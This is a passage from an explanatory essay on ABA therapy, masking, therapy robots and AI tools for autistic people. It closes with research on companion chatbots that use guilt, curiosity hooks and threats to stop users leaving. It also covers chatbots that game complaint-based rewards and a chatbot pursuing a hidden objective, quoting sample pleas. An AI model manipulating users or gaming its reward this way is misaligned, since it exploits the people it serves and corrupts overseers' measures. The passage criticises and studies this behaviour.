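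There is also some physical evidence. *Multimodal evidence and technology−enabled accommodations for autistic adults* cites a twin study that linked more masking to higher long-term levels of the stress hormone cortisol, even after the researchers accounted for factors that twins share, which makes family background a less likely explanation. But high cortisol is not the same as depression, and stress could also make people mask more.

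Results vary considerably between studies. *The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression* points out that earlier researchers recruited people online who described themselves as autistic, and measured their masking and mood at a single point in time. Such studies can't show whether masking or depression came first. A man may become depressed because he masks every day at work, or he may mask because he is depressed and afraid that his colleagues will reject him. In *Camouflaging in autism*, van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025) write that the direction of the relationship was unknown when they began their own research on it.

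The evidence that ABA causes masking is weaker. Thirteen of the 33 autistic adults in the Dutch survey said that they began masking as a result of therapy. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health*, a review, only reports others' concern that ABA and social skills programmes encourage masking. Autistic people who never had ABA also mask, and children can learn to do so among their classmates. To measure what ABA adds, researchers would have to compare masking in treated and untreated people who were alike beforehand.

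Researchers have shown that masking is correlated with poor mental health. Masking plausibly causes some of the distress, and several kinds of evidence support this. The claim that ABA leads to masking is mostly an inference from the therapy's goals and from what former clients say.

That inference is stronger for some target behaviours than for others. A girl who still wants to flap her hands but has learned to keep them still for a reward is masking by definition, whereas one who has learned to ask for a drink is not hiding anything. In the Dutch survey, 21% of autistic adults and families said that reducing self-stimulatory behaviour, such as hand-flapping, was one of the goals, compared with 5% of professionals. Even the higher figure suggests that many programmes did not have this goal.

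### How common is harm?

Nobody knows how often ABA causes lasting distress. The accounts of former clients are good evidence that ABA, as some people received it, did so, and the lack of a randomised trial is a poor reason to doubt them all. But a parent can't learn from these accounts whether this happens to one child in three or one in a hundred.

A survey can overstate or understate how often ABA causes trauma, depending on who chooses to answer. Suppose 1,000 adults had ABA as children and it traumatised 100 of them, or 10%. A researcher posts a survey on social media. Half of the traumatised people answer because they want others to know, but only one in nine of the rest do. The researcher gets 50 replies from traumatised people and 100 from others, and reports a rate of 33%. Suppose instead that the subject is so painful that only one in ten traumatised people answer, while one in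 five of the others do. The researcher then gets 10 replies from traumatised people and 180 from others, and reports a rate of 5%.

The lack of reported harm in the clinical trials is no more informative. Even a carefully monitored small trial can miss a common problem. If a therapy seriously distresses one child in ten, a trial of 20 children has about a 12% chance of including none who would be affected. When researchers don't monitor for harm at all, the lack of reported adverse events is almost no evidence of safety.

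A parent choosing a programme therefore has to weigh fairly good evidence that it can raise IQ scores against an unknown risk. The risk is probably lower in a programme that teaches communication and lets the child stop than in one that trains him to sit still and look at people. That judgement is based on the accounts and the Dutch survey, and nobody has tested it properly.

### Monitoring harm from software

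Trials of mental-health software have a slightly better record of reporting on harm. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* covers 37 studies of programmes for young people, and eight of them (22%) reported on adverse events. In one, four of 80 adolescents said their anxiety was very slightly worse afterwards. In another, there were four adverse events among users of the Spark programme and two in the comparison group. These numbers are too small to show much. They also come from self-help programmes, so they don't show how often researchers look for harm from walking apps or companion chatbots.

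Two of the 37 studies relied on participants to report any distress to the researchers. This is a weak method for software, because an unhappy user can stop opening the app, and the company may see only that the account is inactive.

Researchers can also misread the harm they record in software trials. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues found evidence of unacknowledged harm in studies including a 2016 trial of an iPad app meant to teach autistic children social communication. Dawson and Fletcher-Watson disclose in their commentary that Fletcher-Watson led that trial.

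A minimum monitoring plan would start before the trial, with a published list of possible harms. The list in *Intensive Interaction for children and young people*, the protocol for a trial with children who have profound learning disabilities, includes out-of-character distress, reduced communication, injuries and worse sleep. The researchers ask parents and staff to report these changes, which suits children who can't fill in a questionnaire. A walking app would need a different list, including falls, knee pain, exercising while ill, and guilt about missed goals. For a companion chatbot, researchers could ask about lost sleep, time with friends, and distress when the company changes how the chatbot talks.

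The researchers should then ask everyone, including the comparison group, the same questions before the trial and at fixed times during it. Suppose 500 people use a walking app and 500 don't. If 40 users and 25 non-users report new knee pain, the rates are 8% and 5%, so the app may be responsible for about three cases per 100 users. If the researchers had asked only the users, they might have blamed the app for all eight cases per 100.

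Researchers should send people who quit a separate message to ask why, because the people the app upset most may be among them. Someone outside the company should see the reports as they come in and be able to stop the trial. LaPoint and colleagues want autism journals to require researchers to name an independent body of this kind for each trial. Researchers should also contact participants again a year or more later, because people may not recognise dependence or regret until they have stopped using the product. Researchers should publish the counts for each group, even when they are zero.

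If a company uses complaints to train its chatbot, for example by lowering the reward whenever a user reports distress, the chatbot could learn replies that make users feel better or replies that talk them out of complaining. Complaints would fall either way. To tell the difference, the company needs a second measure of distress that the chatbot can't influence, such as a questionnaire that an outside researcher sends directly to users.

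## Do AI tools for autistic people repeat the same problems?

Engineers have been building robots for autistic children for about 25 years. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, traces the field through 304 studies between 2001 and 2024. A robot says the same thing the same way every time and doesn't get impatient over repeated trials, which appeals to behaviour analysts and to many autistic children. Developers have since added glasses that read faces, chatbots that coach conversation and software that drafts treatment plans. Many of these tools teach by ABA methods, so they can have the same problems as ABA.

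### How a therapy robot runs a lesson

Researchers often use NAO, a plastic humanoid robot just under 60 centimetres tall. *Reinforcement-Based Person-Specific Training for Children with Autism Using a Humanoid Robot NAO* (Karim, Mia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it taught words at an autism centre in Bangladesh. NAO recognises the child's face, looks up that child's lesson, and presents a word and its meaning three times. It then asks for the meaning and waits ten seconds. Speech-recognition software scores how well the reply matches a list of expected words. If the score is high enough, NAO praises the child and goes on to the next word. If the score is too low, or the child says nothing, NAO explains the word again. At the end the child gets a sweet, a mango bar or a banana.

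This is a discrete trial. The robot reacts to the child, but only by a fixed rule, and Karim and colleagues say it never changes how it teaches. The AI recognises faces and speech, and it can still make mistakes. A child who gives the right answer indistinctly may get a low score and no praise. If a child keeps quiet because he wants to stop, the robot gives him another explanation.

A European project called DREAM, which ran from 2014 to 2019, built a robot that could learn. Cameras, depth sensors and microphones tracked the child's gaze, movements and voice. Software estimated how well the child was doing and suggested what the robot should do next. A supervisor could accept the suggestion or replace it, and the software learned from the corrections.

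The walking apps' bandit algorithms learn whatever raises a score, whereas DREAM's software learned to copy a therapist. That made it less likely to find a new trick for keeping a child in his chair, though it could pick up the therapist's bad habits. It also relied on error-prone readings of the child. In realistic conditions, it identified facial expressions correctly about 64% of the time.

The project's engineers also planned for the robot to pause the lesson if a child seemed to lose interest and try to win back his attention, much as Leila's reading tutor did with its animation. Eight staff at an American ABA clinic later tried out a different robot, and one of them thought it could help by blocking the path of a child who was leaving the work area. Blocking the child would be sensible if the door opened onto a car park, but during an ordinary lesson, walking away is one of the few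 ways a child with little speech can refuse.

Many robots that look independent are controlled by a person, often out of sight, who decides everything they say and do. Engineers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up. Mazel and Matu (2021), in *DREAM Lite*, point out that it requires an extra member of staff who understands the therapy. They considered a fully independent robot therapist beyond the technology of the time, and thought it might alarm parents. Their solution for schools was a simpler version of DREAM that the therapist runs from a tablet, without the external sensors. This version, meant for everyday use, therefore has much less AI than the laboratory one.

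| System | What judges the child's response | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Oz robot | A person, often hidden | The same person |
| DREAM | Software, with a supervisor checking | A script and software suggestions, which improve with the supervisor's corrections |
| DREAM Lite | The therapist | The therapist, using a tablet |
| NAO word lessons in Bangladesh | Speech-recognition software | A fixed rule |

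Language models have since allowed therapy robots to improvise. *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025), a Yale dissertation, reports the first use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, to deliver unscripted therapy. An improvising robot can follow a conversation that its programmers didn't foresee. Improvisation also makes consent harder, because parents can no longer read a script before agreeing to it, only a record of the session afterwards.

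### What the trials found

The best evidence on therapy robots comes from two randomised trials that grew out of DREAM, reported in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025). Both tested lessons in imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). In the first trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic, either with a robot or with conventional therapy. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools and homes. Robot-assisted therapy worked as well as standard treatment in both trials, and children in the first were also more engaged with the robot.

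The claim "as well as" is weaker than it sounds. If the 69 children were split evenly, chance could hide a difference of almost half a standard deviation in either direction, about the size of the gain in everyday skills that the York review found after two years of ABA. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) notes that neither trial had an untreated group. Four-year-olds learn to take turns even without therapy, so two equally ineffective treatments could produce the same result.

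The meaning of "standard treatment" in the second trial is also unclear. Mazel and Matu describe an earlier plan to test DREAM Lite in ten schools and centres in Romania, also with five sessions. Two of the five were assessments, which left three half-hour lessons. The comparison children continued ordinary special education while they waited their turn. If the 2025 trial kept that design, it found that three robot lessons added nothing measurable to two weeks of school.

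The older dispute about eye contact also applies to the finding on engagement, because the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, according to The Star. A child who stares at the floor but follows every word would count as less engaged. Children may also find a robot more fun to look at than a therapist. In that case, the measure shows that they like robots, which isn't a therapeutic result.

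Some of the targets are easy to defend. A child who can follow a pointing finger will find it easier to learn what words refer to, and one who can take turns can join in a game. But in one set of DREAM Lite exercises, the child copies movements that stand for anger, fear, joy and sadness, and the robot praises a correct copy. Acting out joy for praise is closer to practice in masking than to learning to recognise other people's emotions, which is a useful skill.

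According to Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, the researchers consulted parents, teachers and children about the design of the 2025 trials. That is more than most ABA researchers did. The DREAM Lite plan was to ask parents whether they were satisfied and staff whether the robot was easy to use. It included no measure of the children's opinions, distress or attempts to leave, although an observer was already coding every trial and a camera was recording every session.

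Karim and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the robot's rewards made any difference. They randomly assigned 50 children to the same lessons either with or without praise and a treat. Each child had five sessions of six or seven minutes, with two words to learn in each. A trainer then tested the children in another room. The rewarded children scored 65% on average and answered in 29 seconds, compared with 46% and 44 seconds for the others.

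These are large differences, and they fit what behaviour analysts have found since the case of Dicky and his glasses. But the test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show that any child still knew the word "goat" a week later. The children got praise and food together, so the trial can't show whether praise alone would have been enough. And since both groups had the robot, the trial shows that rewards work but doesn't test whether the robot helped.

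The report is also careless in places. The researchers give the rewarded group an average age of 7.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is impossible if every child was between 7 and 13, as they also write. They measured emotion by running software over videos of the children's faces. They counted a neutral expression as positive even though they interpreted it as a sign of avoiding the robot, so a bored child could raise the score for positive emotion.

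The school and the children's guardians agreed to the study, and a volunteer sat beside each child for safety. The paper doesn't mention asking the children or recording adverse events. It treats food as an ordinary reward, which ASAN says therapists should never do. Giving a child a banana after a seven-minute lesson is much milder than making Dicky's breakfast depend on his progress, but the principle is the same, and the robot's designers show no sign of being aware of objections to it.

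In 2019 Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University reported a similar trial of smart glasses that recognise another person's facial expression and tell the wearer what it is. The 71 children in the trial were aged 6 to 12 and already having ABA. After six weeks, parents' ratings of social skills had risen about 4.6 points more among children who also used the glasses at home. Three other main measures showed no reliable difference, and parents knew whether their child had the glasses. The goal was easier to defend than eye contact because the glasses gave children information about other people. However, a label such as "happy" can be wrong, and a polite smile can hide irritation.

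Pooled trials leave it unclear whether robots help autistic children. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combines five trials with 151 autistic children and finds an average benefit of 0.45 standard deviations for social and communication skills. The uncertainty range is −0.52 to 1.42, so the true effect could be anything from moderate harm to a very large benefit. Individual studies can be more favourable. In *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, Hedrih (2025) reports a study in which children improved more with a robot than with a human therapist or in a control group.

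*Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* describes a small trial with children aged about one and a half to three. Some clearly improved and others got worse, a difference that an average would have hidden. The paper concludes that robots may not be appropriate for all young autistic children.

At least one team looked for harm. In *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children*, therapists recorded how 37 children reacted over 12 sessions. Some children worked with the NAO robot and the others had ordinary therapy. All 37 finished, and the therapists saw no adverse events or signs of discomfort. That is reassuring about common problems, but with so few children the true rate could still be as high as 8%, and higher for the robot group alone. The therapists were also watching for visible discomfort, which a child who has learned to sit still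 may not show.

### How robot researchers see autism

The most detailed criticism of this research is a chapter of *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) that reviews 142 papers from 2016 to 2022. It found that 129 of the papers followed the medical model, treating autism as a deficit to correct. (The chapter gives this share as 93.5%, but 129 out of 142 is 91%.) In 122 papers, the robot's purpose was diagnosis or treatment. Most of the studies left autistic people out of the design stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage.

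The review also objects to the robots' role. Most of the 76 studies with human-like robots had the robot act as a mentor to the autistic person, and 15 studies used animal-like robots in the same role. Psychologists once described autistic children as lacking a basic human ability to understand other minds, and Rizvi argues that using a machine to teach them to be more human repeats the insult. Many of the children may not have taken it that way, and some probably liked the robots. The review cites evidence that autistic children prefer robots that don't look human, but only about 14% of the studies used one. Researchers may have chosen humanoid robots more because of what they thought the children should become than because of what the children would enjoy.

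The figure of 129 needs some care, because the reviewers counted every paper about therapy or diagnosis as following the medical model. That would include a paper on a robot that taught a boy to ask for water, as well as one on a robot that trained him to make eye contact. A search of the papers' wording gives a less extreme picture, with terms such as "abnormal" or "typically developing" in 27 papers and explicit deficit language in 11. The evidence on participation is more damaging, because even if a researcher has good reasons for building a robot that teaches speech, it is hard to think of a good reason for not asking any autistic person what it should teach.

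Robot developers reply that a person stays in charge, as in both 2025 trials. This answers the fear of leaving a child alone with a machine, but a supervisor who shares the goals built into the robot won't question them. Developers also point to a shortage of therapists, and HealthDay (2026) quotes David's team on "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". That saving is still mostly unproven. The robot in the first trial worked alongside a human mediator, and DREAM Lite needs a therapist to hold the tablet, so a clinic could end up paying for both a therapist and a robot.

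Developers have also accepted part of the criticism. Ramnauth and colleagues, who build such robots, find limited evidence that the benefits last or carry over to other settings, and note that few studies include adults. Ramnauth has also built robots for autistic adults, who can say what they want from a robot and switch it off.

Many developers may never have thought about these questions. For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who make robots, chatbots and similar systems. Nearly all had overlooked what their products might lead users to believe about how people ought to communicate. For instance, users of a chatbot that always opens with small talk could conclude that friendly people always do the same. The sample is small, but the oversight resembles the one that Winett and Winkler found in classroom research in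 1972.

### Software that writes the plan

*AI-Augmented Behavior Analysis for Children with Developmental Disabilities* (Ghafghazi, Carnett and colleagues, 2021) proposes software that would write a child's treatment plan, whereas a robot carries out a plan that somebody else has written. Cameras, microphones, wristbands and brain-wave sensors would collect data on the child. AI would look for patterns in the data, draft a personal treatment plan and explain which data led to it, and the behaviour analyst would make the decisions. This is a design rather than a tested product, but it shows that the choice of goals enters when the plan is written.

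Some of the proposal would help the child directly. The researchers write that agitation usually comes from unrecognised physical or sensory discomfort, and they want to use wristband data to help find the triggers. If a girl's heart rate jumps whenever the hand dryer runs, for example, the school can turn off the dryer. The researchers would also track sleep before and after therapy, which few ABA studies have done.

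Other parts repeat the old targets of applied behaviour analysis. The list of behaviours to detect includes repeated words or sounds "without contextual or functional meaning", but software can't determine that a phrase means nothing to the child who keeps saying it. If a child makes repetitive movements during a game, the game could automatically switch him to another activity without anyone having to decide that the movement was doing harm at the time.

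Detection errors could also make a plan look better than it is. Take a boy who moves his hand to his head 2,000 times a day, mostly to scratch or to flap beside his ear. Ten of these movements are real blows. A detector catches nine of the ten and mistakes 2% of the harmless movements for blows:

| | Before the plan | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Real blows | 10 | 10 |
| Real blows detected | 9 | 9 |
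| Harmless movements | 1,990 | 995 |
| False alarms | 40 | 20 |
| Blows shown on the chart | 49 | 29 |

The chart shows a fall of about 40% in self-injury, but the boy still hits himself as often as before. The only change is that he flaps half as much. If the software uses that chart to evaluate its plans, it will recommend more plans like this one. The detector classifies 98% of movements correctly, but harmless movements are so much more common than blows that the ones it mistakes for blows outnumber the real ones.

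Language models can now draft treatment goals from a few lines of notes, which could save analysts a good deal of paperwork. But decades of treatment plans include goals about eye contact and "quiet hands", and a model trained on those plans may propose the same goals. Researchers could test this by giving a model the notes on the six-year-old who flaps when he is happy and screams at his lunchbox, then checking whether it suggests teaching him to keep his hands still or to use a "help" card. Autistic adults should rate the goals alongside behaviour analysts, because scoring the software only on how closely it matches the analysts' own plans could reward it for copying their mistakes.

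### Chatbots that coach conversation

*The use of Artificial Intelligence for Intervention and Assessment* (Sideraki and Anagnostopoulos, 2025) reviews chatbots meant to help autistic children practise talking. One team trained a chatbot on 400,000 sentences from children's conversations and compared it with two others. It did well on politeness and on understanding what the user meant, but the team hadn't tested whether talking to it helped anyone. A separate review of chatbots for disabled people found that only 15 of 192 articles included assessments by users with special needs.

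The review is a weak source. It describes two robot studies in almost identical words, so its other summaries are worth checking before use. The chatbot studies it covers also date from 2018 to 2020, and today's language models hold a conversation far better than the chatbots in those studies did.

Improving a chatbot doesn't settle what a good conversation is. An AI coach could reward an autistic girl for asking "How was your weekend?" and mark her down for talking at length about trains. She might want to learn that routine, and it could help her at a new school. But autistic people often get on well with each other without it. Rizvi and colleagues cite research in which pairs of autistic people had high rapport, which suggests that many conversations fail because two styles don't match rather than because one person lacks skill. A coach that corrects only the girl makes her do all the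 adjusting.

Speech devices avoid most of this problem because the user decides what to say. Sideraki and Anagnostopoulos describe communication aids that use AI to predict the next word, so that a person who can't speak can build sentences faster. But the predictions have to include "no", "stop" and "I hate this", because a device that made polite phrases easier to reach would nudge its user towards politeness.

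### Tools that autistic adults choose

Many autistic adults use ordinary chatbots, which nobody designed as therapy. Suppose an autistic accountant gets the message "Interesting approach. Let's circle back." from her manager. She asks a language model whether he is annoyed. It tells her he probably has doubts and suggests she ask which part he wants to change. She has it draft a reply, deletes a cheerful opening line that doesn't sound like her, and sends the rest.

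She chose the goal, sees the suggestion before it affects anyone, and can ignore it without losing her lunch or her favourite music. The software changes only her message, not her gestures, facial expressions or voice. It may even save her effort if handling difficult conversations in writing lets her mask less in the office.

Autistic people and experts can want different things from these tools. In 2024 JiWoong Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 11 autistic adults ask a chatbot and a disguised human adviser about their own difficulties at work. The participants strongly preferred the chatbot, but a coach who works with autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. The coach may have noticed real mistakes, and a pleasant answer isn't always a good one, as Meta found when it trained its chatbot on heart reactions. But in the history of ABA, professionals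 have often overruled what autistic adults said they found useful. To find out who was right, researchers would need to check what happened at work after people followed the advice.

A person can also choose to use the tool without choosing its idea of normal. If the accountant asks for a "professional" version of her message, the model applies a standard it has learned mostly from people who aren't autistic. She could tell it to keep her directness and change only what might cause offence, but first she has to notice that it has been making her messages less direct. Otherwise she could come to depend on it, like the people who had Claude write to a romantic interest for them, and to believe that her own sentences are always wrong.

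Her freedom also depends on her employer. If the company runs every email through a tone checker and counts the warnings, she no longer sets the goal, even though the software may be the same. Rizvi and colleagues cite research on hiring software that can misread a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. An applicant who asks a chatbot to help her rehearse eye contact for an interview assessed by such software makes a free choice only in a narrow sense, because she is practising to meet the software's criteria.

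The people who talk with autistic people could also receive the training. Rizvi describes a short online course without AI that taught 19 technology workers how to communicate with autistic colleagues. Before the course, 12 of 18 could identify four suitable ways to make communication less stressful, and afterwards 17 could. But when the researchers described an unfamiliar situation, only 11 of the 19 recognised what might be stressing the autistic colleague. The workers had trouble applying what they had learned to a new setting, a difficulty that behaviour analysts usually report in autistic children.

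## When does reinforcement become manipulation?

Parents, teachers and employers reward some behaviour and ignore the rest, mostly without a plan. If other people already shape everything we do, it isn't obvious why deliberate shaping should be worse. In *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*, the psychologists Carl Rogers and B. F. Skinner (1956) took opposing views on this. Skinner had done the animal research behind ABA, while Rogers had developed a talking therapy in which the client, rather than the therapist, sets the direction.

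Skinner thought nobody escapes control. A wage, a frown and a therapist's warm attention all change what people do. A parent who refuses to plan such consequences still supplies them, and leaves the results to chance or to someone with worse motives. In his 1953 textbook, extracted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 15*, he argued that people can't avoid the problems of control by refusing to admit that control is possible. In a later book, quoted in the Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 6*, he praised the struggle for freedom but regretted the slogan it had produced, that all control of behaviour is wrong.

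Rogers agreed that psychologists were learning to control behaviour, but asked who would control whom, and for what purpose. Research can show how to make a child quieter or more outspoken, but somebody still has to choose which to aim for. Rogers wanted to help people set and revise their own goals, and to leave his clients less dependent on him. Skinner answered that the goals people call their own also come from earlier influences. They resumed the argument in a 1962 dialogue, transcribed in Integral Life's *A Dialogue on Education and Control*.

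Skinner was right that unplanned influence can do damage. Lovaas and his students made Beth's self-injury worse with attention they didn't mean as a reward. But unlike a neighbour who frowns at a loud radio, a behaviour analyst and a bandit algorithm record what works and change their approach when a person resists. Deliberate shaping is therefore more powerful, for good or ill, though it also leaves a plan that others can inspect. Whether it is wrong depends on its purpose, as Rogers said, and on the means.

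### Four accounts of manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what they weren't initially inclined to do. Honest advice does that too, so philosophers have tried to say what else manipulation involves. (The law has its own definitions.)

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that undermines someone's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by the same authors, adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. A shopping site would be manipulating a customer in this sense if it learned that he buys on impulse after midnight and showed him countdown clocks only then. But manipulation isn't always hidden. If a mother sighs that her son should enjoy his party and she'll be fine alone, he may know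 she is trying to make him feel guilty and still stay at home.

Secrecy matters a good deal in practice. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. For some of them, the chat window pointed out and explained the chatbot's tactics and disclosed its hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who had an ordinary conversation with it. The experiment can't separate the effect of understanding a tactic from the effect of a plain warning not to trust the chatbot.

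On another view, manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, discusses the most influential version, Noggle's, on which a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that he himself thinks is mistaken. A salesman does this when he frightens a customer with a crime wave he has invented. But suppose a landlord who wants a tenant to leave finds out what she cares about, then truthfully tells her about a flat near her mother. Her reasoning works as it should. Many people would still say he manipulated her if he would have told her the house was haunted had that been more likely to work.

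Some philosophers treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. This account fits nagging and sulking, which don't look much like trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists both among the tactics that a hypothetical Irving might use on Tonya. Tonya can still refuse, but Irving has made refusing unpleasant. The account misses manipulation by charm, as when a man flatters his aunt into changing her will without putting any pressure on her. It also covers too much, because a college that needs an answer by Friday puts pressure on an applicant without manipulating her.

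On Klenk's own account, a manipulator uses whatever works and is indifferent to whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. This account fits the landlord. A father who fakes chest pains to make his son quit smoking seems to be a counterexample, because he cares that his son has a good reason to stop. Klenk could answer that the father didn't care whether the fake pains revealed that reason. A bored lifeguard is a harder case for Klenk. He waves swimmers out of the water because it is closing time and doesn't care whether they understand why, but he isn't manipulating them.

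Indifference is still the most useful of these ideas for software, because we can apply it without finding an intention in the program. We can ask whether its designers reward it only for results, and whether anything in the design limits how it gets them.

### Four cases

A teacher puts up a chart offering one token for each finished worksheet and ten minutes of extra play for ten tokens. A man asks an app to get him walking 7,000 steps a day. A therapist gives a four-year-old his toy trains only when he looks her in the eye. When a user says goodbye, a companion chatbot replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

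| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it bypass or corrupt reasoning? | Is there pressure? | Is it indifferent to good reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom tokens | No | No | Slight | Only if nobody asks whether the worksheets are worth doing |
| Walking coach | Partly: he knows the goal, but not why he gets each message | Not if the messages are true | Slight, since he can delete the app | Partly, if the reward counts only steps |
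| Eye-contact therapy | Not from the parents, but perhaps from the child | Largely bypasses it | Yes, because he wants his trains | Often |
| Guilt at goodbye | The plea is open, but the company's motive isn't | Yes, by suggesting that the chatbot will suffer | Yes | Yes, if the company rewards only longer chats |

The token scheme is the least manipulative, because the children know the terms and can work out whether the play is worth the worksheets. The teacher may still have chosen a poor target, as Winett and Winkler complained in 1972, but that doesn't make the scheme manipulative.

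The walking coach is less clear-cut than it looks, because the man's request covers the goal better than it covers the method. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes settings that a user chooses from changes that a robot makes by itself. The man chose his step goal and perhaps the hours when the app may message him. He didn't choose to be reminded of his late father's heart attack, which the app does because such messages raise his step count. Letting him choose every message would solve that problem, but the paper points out that settings take effort and put people with less time or technical confidence at a disadvantage. A designer could instead let the software choose only among messages that are true and that the man would accept if he saw the whole list.

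The accounts of manipulation are least helpful for judging eye-contact training. A four-year-old can't weigh most reasons, so adults often have to bypass his reasoning, as when they teach him to keep away from a hot stove. If that always counted as manipulation, much of child-rearing would be manipulative. The better objection to the eye-contact programme is that it mainly serves the people looking at him. His smiles aren't evidence against this if the therapist has trained those too.

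### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A chatbot's plea when its user says goodbye can work by negative reinforcement, like a car's seat-belt alarm. But the alarm warns of a real danger, which is a good reason to buckle up, while the reason the chatbot gives for staying is, as far as anyone knows, false.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how often this happens. They had a language model play the user in six companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other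 tactics were to imply that leaving would hurt the chatbot, to demand an answer, and to describe the chatbot grabbing the user's arm.

The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. This shows that companies can avoid such replies, but not that the companies behind the other five apps intended them. Users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and a model could also learn clinginess from fiction or from training on user approval. The paper's abstract is a little misleading because it describes the sample as 1,200 "real farewells", although a language model played the user, and its 37% figure excludes Flourish.

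De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The averages were:

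| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

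All five replies kept people longer. The "one more thing" reply produced nearly 16 times as many messages as the plain farewell (the paper's figure is up to 14 times). The ratio is large partly because hardly anyone wrote back after a plain farewell. The absolute difference was about three messages and 82 seconds.

The "one more thing" reply kept people chatting by making them curious, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Guilt explained none of the effect, and people didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

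The last column of the table is the most worrying. People rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but the most effective one made them no more likely to quit. A company that tracks cancellations would learn to drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep the one that provokes curiosity.

These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, which may be too short for guilt to develop. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked why. Another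 woman tried to end things with a companion that criticised her clothes, and it frightened her by writing that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had based that character on a mentally ill man in a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from an attempt to retain customers.

Chen and Hiniker recruited some of their participants from people who had posted online about their AI relationships, so their study can't show how common such messages are. It does suggest that a sense of obligation matters more after months than after fifteen minutes.

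Other researchers have begun to turn these findings into tests and design advice. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, rates one dialogue "safe" because the model lets the user leave without trying to stop them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on such chatbots, recommends that they let conversations end naturally and never show jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. A chatbot following this advice could still say that it enjoyed the conversation. The curiosity hook shows no distress, so designers need the advice about natural endings to rule it out.

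### When a system changes what people want

A company could defend its chatbot's pleading by pointing to satisfied long-term users. Their satisfaction may be sincere, but the chatbot may also have produced it.

Suppose Maya starts using a companion app. At first she would score an evening with friends at 10 and an evening with the companion at 4. If the app's policy is to say a plain goodbye when she leaves, she spends four evenings a week with friends and three with the companion. If its policy is to plead with her to stay, she spends one with friends and six with the companion, and after some months her tastes change. By then she finds friends tiring and would score an evening with them at 3 and an evening with the companion at 8.

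| Policy | Scored by her earlier preferences | Scored by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbyes | (4 × 10) + (3 × 4) = **52** | (4 × 3) + (3 × 8) = **36** |
| Pleading | (1 × 10) + (6 × 4) = **34** | (1 × 3) + (6 × 8) = **51** |

The plain policy is much better than pleading by her earlier preferences, but much worse by her later ones. If the company surveys her after a year, she will sincerely say that the app has been good for her. But she has those later preferences only because the app pleaded, so her approval can't show that it was right to plead.

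Skinner's novel *Walden Two* describes a community whose planners arrange for people to want what is good for the group. Time magazine called its fictional founder, Frazier, Skinner's alter ego. The members are content, but that alone doesn't prove Frazier right, since a worse planner could have made them content with something else.

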